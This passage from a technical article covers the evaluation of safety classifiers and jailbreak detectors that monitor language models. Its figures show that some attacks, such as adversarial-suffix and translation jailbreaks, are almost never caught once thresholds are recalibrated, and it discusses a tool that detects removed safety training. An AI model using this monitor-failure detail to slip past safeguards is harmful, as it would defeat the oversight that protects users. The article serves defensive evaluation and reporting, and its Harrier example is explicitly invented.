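Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could raise the rate to about 9% with 200 calibration prompts, and 16 of the 20 results are above that. If MTK's scores were normal with a constant spread, its results would correspond to shifts of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations, so the half-standard-deviation example is near the low end of that range.

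Equally small samples from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower false-positive rate, so the small number of Dolly prompts was not the cause. Thresholds set on ToxicChat also transferred better to WildChat, another collection of real prompts, than those set on Dolly. Another problem is that the reference data for MTK and the linear probe already included other Dolly prompts, which probably helps explain why Dolly prompts got such low scores.

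Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2 its average detection rate across the twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, so much of its apparent success had depended on the extra false alarms. Some families had a high AUROC and almost no detection:

| Jailbreak family | Monitored model | MTK's AUROC | Caught after recalibration |
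|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adversarial suffix) | Llama-3-8B | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama-2-7B | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Zulu (translation) | Llama-2-7B | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | Mistral-7B | 0.925 | 10.8% |

This can happen when attacks of one kind all get similar scores. If every attack scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

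At a target of 1%, no internals-based detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. MTK on Llama-3 caught 17.4%, although it had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962.

Adding examples of a missed attack can help a classifier detect it, but can also reduce detection of other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and reset the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of both SAA and the other families, whose average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

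The study set up each detector and its threshold separately for each monitored model. It therefore shows the effect of changing the traffic, but doesn't test a threshold on an unseen model. When a threshold is carried over to a new model, both the model and the traffic may change at once. The effect of traffic also varied between models, from 11.6% to 27.2% for MTK, so a correction that works on one model may be wrong for another.

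*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a similar difference with a text-comparison guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail's calibrated thresholds raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, but on new harmless tasks they flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Zero alarms in 192 replies is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of at most about 1.5%, so chance during calibration can't explain either result.

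### A threshold test that left models out

Messenger (2026) tested thresholds on left-out models in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, but for a tool that classifies whole models rather than prompts or responses. The tool checks whether someone has removed or altered a model's safety training. It runs matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and measures how far apart the two groups' activations are, in standard deviations. It rates a large separation "pass", a small one "critical" and anything in between "warning".

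For each of 14 models, Messenger recalculated the two thresholds from the other 13 and classified the one left out. Ten came out right. These are the four errors, with the share of 20 harmful requests that each model complied with:

| Model | Separation | Label | Prediction | Complied | Messenger's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | Pass | Critical | 95% | The label is misleading |
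| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals edited out | 3.33 | Warning | Critical | 93% | The label is too lenient |
| Gemma-2-9B with refusals edited out | 4.54 | Warning | Pass | 100% | A real miss: the edit rotated the direction between the groups but kept them apart |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | Critical | Pass | 97% | A real miss: fine-tuning changed behaviour but left the activations' structure intact |

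If we accept the first two explanations, the tool was right about 12 of the 14 models. Messenger still reports 10, which is the better figure because correcting labels only where the prediction was wrong can only raise the score. Ten out of 14 is 71%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 88%. Calling every model a "pass" would have got seven right.

The error on the edited Llama may simply reflect how few models had the label "warning". There were only two, so when one was left out, the boundaries of that category depended on the other. The "pass" threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out. Nine of the 14 models descend from Llama 3, so most left-out models were closely related to some of the other 13.

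The 71% can't be used to predict how a prompt classifier would do, because this tool produces one verdict per model, while a prompt classifier produces thousands of scores. A team can estimate a false-positive rate from those scores. But its pooled threshold can be just as unstable if it depends on a few unusual models.

### When harm is rare

A small error in the threshold matters most when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose an operator receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It raises 800 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 62% of alarms are correct. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

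$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The operator then switches to a new model on which all scores are half a standard deviation higher. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises by about a fifth of a percentage point, to 0.26%, and the true-positive rate rises to 91%. The classifier raises about 910 correct alarms and 2,600 false ones, so only 26% of alarms are correct, even though the AUROC is still 0.998.

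With the same share of harmful requests, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct ones, even if the classifier catches every harmful request. At 3.4%, there are about 34,000 false alarms. That many may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the request to a slower, more accurate classifier, but not if it blocks the user.

An operator that needs a false-positive rate as low as 0.05% needs about 20,000 harmless requests to set the threshold with the same relative precision that 1,000 give for a 1% target. Using unlabelled traffic also becomes riskier, because the 0.1% of requests that are harmful outnumber the 0.05% the operator intends to flag. Even if the classifier ranked every harmful request above every harmless one, a threshold set on that traffic would miss half of the harmful requests.

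## How to report the result for a classifier that will be deployed

The person who decides whether to deploy a safety classifier often had no part in testing it. They need to know how closely the tested models, serving setups and traffic resemble their own, and they can't learn that from an average AUROC.

### Guidelines to borrow from

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares text classifiers and notes that there is no common standard for evaluating them, but three guidelines from other fields cover most of what a report needs.

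The closest reporting guideline is TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist by Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. It is for medical prediction models whose data come from several hospitals, regions or studies, but most items still make sense with "monitored model" in place of "hospital". Researchers should report performance with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each hospital, and any differences between the development and test data. Performance can drop when the population changes. In an accompanying explanation, Debray and colleagues give the example of the Wells score, which predicts blood clots in deep veins. It was developed for outpatients and was only slightly better than chance in hospital inpatients.

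TRIPOD-Cluster does not cover repeated measurements of the same individual. A leave-one-model-out test has similar repetition, because the same prompt usually goes through every model. *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), covers this with an item on dependencies between training and test data. Researchers who use it also report the population the claim is about, the hardware, the version of every software package, and the contexts in which the findings may not hold.

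The REFORMS checklist is meant for scientific claims. Kapoor and colleagues exclude commercial prediction systems, partly because companies can often easily check whether predictions came true. That reason doesn't apply to safety classifiers, because an operator hears about false alarms but may never learn of a missed attack. The checklist is therefore more useful here than its stated scope suggests.

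*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a summary of one or two pages to accompany every released model. The summary includes decision thresholds, out-of-scope uses, and results for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups, since good averages for women and for Black people can hide a failure on Black women. By the same reasoning, a team that tests several serving setups should report results for each pairing of model and setup.

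### The template

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Version, what it reads, its base model and training data | It may already know a "new" model's relatives |
| Monitored models | Exact version, size, architecture and lineage | Relatives make the test look larger than it is |
| Held-out unit | Everything removed in each fold | It limits the claim |
| Prompts | Sources, number of distinct requests, any overlap with training | Many variants of one request are little better than one case |
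| Labels | Who labelled what, under which policy, and the harm rate for each model | Differences in labelling can look like differences between models |
| Tuning rule | Settings tried, and the data used to choose | Tuning on the held-out model inflates its score |
| Every fold | Number of cases and AUROC with its interval | An average can hide a failure |
| Worst fold | The lowest result on each metric | The next model may do as badly |
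| Interval for a new model | 95% prediction interval and number of independent groups | A confidence interval for the mean is too narrow |
| Detection | True-positive rate beside the false-positive rate actually achieved | The intended rate may not hold on a new model |
| Threshold rule | How the team set it, and any data it used from the new model | "Zero-shot" can mean several things |
| Factors held constant | GPU, engine, precision, batch size, chat template, sampling settings | The test has no information about changing them |
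| Out of scope | Models, setups and traffic not covered | It discourages readers from stretching the claim |

The base model also matters for classifiers other than Llama Guard. According to *TRACE* (2026), the text classifiers PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are built on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so Qwen models aren't entirely unseen for them.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that the adversarial-suffix attacks in the dataset they used shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix. They built a second set with 850 distinct requests. They also audited two sets of labels and found that these did not reliably track actionable harm, so they describe their true-positive rates as the share of attack prompts detected rather than the share of harmful outputs prevented. Policies differ too, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that this leads to conflicting interpretations of the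 same labels.

The threshold needs its own entry because a classifier can rank cases well and still have a poor threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard had the best average score on a measure that ignores thresholds, but its F1 on two sets of prompts was lower than that of LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own classifier. A classifier that answers in words also has a kind of threshold. Qwen3Guard can label a case "controversial", which *PGuard* (2026) counts as unsafe when comparing classifiers. Counting it as safe would give fewer alarms.

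Debray and colleagues advise against choosing thresholds by purely statistical criteria such as the Youden index, which maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of either rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a one-point change in the false-positive rate affects 999 times as many requests as a one-point change in the true-positive rate.

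### What recent documents disclose

Tehabsim and colleagues nearly follow the template for reporting monitored models. They give the exact version of all four models, the software commit and random seed used with each, and the results for each.

*PGuard* tests a classifier that reads the internals of the model it protects, and names four such models, all from the Qwen line. The labels for prompts and responses come from public benchmarks. The model that reads a response in such a test may not be the one that wrote it, so a report should name both.

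Artificial Analysis ran its classifiers on 7,232 prompts and scored no responses, although one of its three datasets includes them, so it has no results by responding model. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to screen prompts, but one who wants to screen responses can't rely on the scores. Artificial Analysis publishes every instruction it gave the classifiers and the temperature. For its speed tests, it names the class of GPU (B200) and two engines (vLLM and SGLang), but doesn't specify which engine served each classifier or the numerical precision.

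The introduction to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims strong detection across many languages. That claim is about the text and is not evidence about which models' responses the classifier can handle.

### Matching the claim to the design

Even with good results, each design supports only a limited claim:

| Design | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Random split of pooled data, one setup | Works on new prompts to these models, on this setup |
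| Hold out one size at a time, one setup | Works on unseen sizes within these families, on this setup |
| Hold out whole families, one setup | Works on unseen families of similar design, on this setup |
| Hold out types of architecture, with several families of each, one setup | Works on unseen types of architecture like those tested, on this setup |
| Hold out whole families, and test each on several setups also used in training | Works on unseen families across the tested setups |
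| Hold out families and setups together | Works on unseen families and on new setups like those tested |
| Test the actual model on its actual setup | Works on this model, on this setup, with similar traffic |

Testing more models from the same family doesn't justify a broader claim. *PGuard*'s four monitored models are all Qwen models, so good results from holding out each in turn would support only a claim about unseen Qwen models.

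Wording can also make a claim seem broader than it is. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes its training data as producing "backbone-agnostic" safety classifiers. The term means that developers can fine-tune different base models on the data and get similarly good classifiers. A hurried reader could think it means that the classifiers work whichever model they monitor.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe LEMON as suited to "any unseen LLM", although they tested it only on fairly small dense transformers. Their abstract gives its lead over the strongest baseline as "up to 14" points. That matches the average lead on the ten additional models, but the lead in the main rotation was 9.6 points, a figure readers will find only in the full results.

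### A completed report

In this invented example, a classifier called Harrier reads activations and flags responses that help with a harmful request. Its developers tested it on six models from unrelated families, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses.

| Held-out model | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster-8B | 0.98 | 65% | 0.6% |
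| Birch-7B | 0.97 | 60% | 0.8% |
| Cedar-12B | 0.97 | 58% | 0.7% |
| Dune-9B | 0.91 | 50% | 2.9% |
| Elm-14B | 0.98 | 63% | 0.5% |
| Fern-4B | 0.96 | 34% | 0.2% |
| Mean | 0.96 | 55% | 1.0% |
| 95% prediction interval for a new model | 0.85 to 0.99 | 25% to 82% | 0.06% to 7.2% |

The other entries are short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Harrier 1.2, a small neural network that compares activations with those from 600 anchor prompts. The deployed version trains on all six models |
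| Monitored models | Chat versions released in 2026. Dune-9B is a hybrid and the rest are dense. No known distillation between families |
| Held-out unit | Whole family |
| Prompts | 3,000 distinct English requests in five blocks. Each fold holds out a block along with the model |
| Labels | Two annotators, one policy, model names hidden. 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless responses per model |
| Tuning rule | 20 settings, chosen by an inner rotation over the training families |
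| Worst fold | Dune-9B for AUROC and false alarms, Fern-4B for detection |
| Interval for a new model | Calculated on the log-odds scale from six independent families |
| Threshold rule | The highest of the thresholds that flag 1% on each training family. The new model supplies activations for the anchor prompts and no labels |
| Factors held constant | One A100 80GB, vLLM 0.11.0, bf16, batches of 16, each model's official chat template, temperature 0 |
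| Out of scope | Mixture-of-experts models, models above 14 billion parameters, quantised models, other languages, other setups |

Harrier's false-positive rate for a new model could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 7%, so deployers should not rely on its average rate, even though that average exactly matches the target.

Harrier also does poorly on the two weak folds for different reasons. It ranks Fern-4B's responses nearly as well as the others, but its threshold is too high there. If the scores are roughly normal, resetting the threshold to a 1% false-alarm rate would raise detection from 34% to about 56%. On Dune-9B, the same reset would lower detection from 50% to about 33%, because the current threshold is too low there and catches more harmful responses only by raising more false alarms. A deployer with a model like Fern-4B mainly needs to recalibrate the threshold, while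 one with a hybrid like Dune-9B probably needs a better classifier.

The developers might be tempted to sum this up as "Harrier generalises across architectures." A defensible version is longer:

> We held out each of six model families in turn. Classifiers trained with Harrier's method had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the held-out family. With a threshold set without labels from that family, they caught 34–65% of harmful responses and flagged 0.2–2.9% of harmless ones. All models ran on one A100 GPU with vLLM in bf16, and five of the six were dense transformers.

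- **"Generalises" became a set of results in the past tense.** The original promises something about every future model. The ranges let readers judge how much the results varied.
- **"Harrier" became "Harrier's training method".** Six different classifiers earned those scores, and the developers will deploy a seventh.
- **"Architectures" became "families".** One hybrid is too few for a claim about architecture.
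- **The threshold sentence is new.** A good AUROC on a new model doesn't guarantee useful alarms.
- **The last sentence is new.** A study on one GPU and one engine can't support a claim about others.

### From the report to live traffic

A deployer can use the report to decide whether Harrier is worth trying. If their model or setup is on the out-of-scope list, the scores are only a rough guide. Either way, the next step is an *acceptance test*, which measures the classifier on the deployer's own model and serving setup.

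The deployer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, for example catching at least 40% of harmful responses and flagging at most 2% of harmless ones. Debray and colleagues mention a common suggestion of at least 100 cases with the outcome (here, a harmful response) and 100 without, and add that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. With 100 harmful responses, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the deployer should look for about 50 catches rather than 40 to be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 40%.

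A sample of 100 harmless responses is far too small to measure the false-positive rate. A classifier that flags 3% of harmless responses would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100. A sample of 1,000 is more sensible, preferably from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend reporting detection separately for each kind of attack.

The deployer should test the classifier with the supplied threshold before recalibrating it. Debray and colleagues repeat a similar rule from the original TRIPOD guidance, that researchers should measure how a prediction model performs on new data before adjusting it. They also ask for results from both before and after the adjustment. For a safety classifier, the first result shows whether the supplied threshold carried over, and the second should come from cases that weren't used for recalibration.

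If the classifier passes, the deployer can run it on live traffic for a few weeks while existing safeguards stay on, logging its alarms without acting on them. This trial shows how many alarms reviewers would have to handle and how much delay the classifier adds. For example, if it flagged 1% of 50,000 responses, reviewers would have 500 alarms to check.

Ordinary traffic contains too few attacks for the trial to measure how many the classifier misses, unless the deployer adds known attacks. Attackers may also change their methods once the classifier starts blocking them, so the detection rate could fall after the trial.

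### When to test again

Neither TRIPOD-Cluster nor REFORMS includes a schedule for retesting after a change of inference engine, precision or GPU. The evidence in earlier sections suggests something like this:

| Change | Test to run |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned monitored model | Full acceptance test with fresh labels |
| Quantisation | Rerun the attacks, label the new responses, and measure detection at the chosen false-positive rate |
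| New chat template | Full test for a probe, a smaller sample for a text classifier |
| New engine, GPU, batch size or 16-bit format | Replay saved cases for a text classifier or probe, full test for a telemetry-based classifier |
| New classifier version or threshold | Full acceptance test |
| None for several months | Repeat the test on recent traffic and attacks |

Testing a quantised model takes more than a replay, because quantisation can change which attacks succeed and, as Duan's results suggest, lower detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

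For a replay, the deployer saves about 2,000 conversations. After a change, they run them through the model again, without letting it write new responses, and count how many of the classifier's verdicts differ. At the highest rate Khatri found for matching text, rounding would change about three verdicts in 2,000. Ten or more changed verdicts would be hard to explain by rounding alone and should trigger the full test. Khatri's probes had easier tasks than detecting harm, so deployers should find their own normal rate by replaying the conversations at different batch sizes on the old setup. A replay can't show whether the model now writes more harmful responses, so it's also worth rerunning a small set of attacks.

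### If this costs too much

A small team may not have the resources to do all this. Filling in the template takes little time, since the team already knows most of the entries, but labelling takes much longer. At one minute per response and with one annotator, Harrier's 14,400 labels would take 240 hours, while an acceptance test with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses would take about 18.

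An operator with one model, one setup and a tight budget should therefore spend the money on the acceptance test and skip the rotation. A vendor doesn't have that option, because it can't test on models that its customers haven't chosen yet. It can still save money by fixing the classifier's settings in advance, and by testing on one setup and admitting it. Its minimum report would have five parts:

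1. The exact version of each model, and what each fold held out.
2. The AUROC, true-positive rate and false-positive rate for every fold, with the number of cases.
3. The source of the threshold.
4. The GPU, engine, precision, batch size and chat template.
5. The kinds of model, setup and traffic that remain untested.

Readers can work out the mean, the worst fold and the prediction interval from the second part. Mitchell and colleagues accept that companies may keep proprietary training details private, and a vendor can withhold those details here and still report all five parts.

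Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers disclose. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code and data in 2018, and over 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise might have happened anyway.
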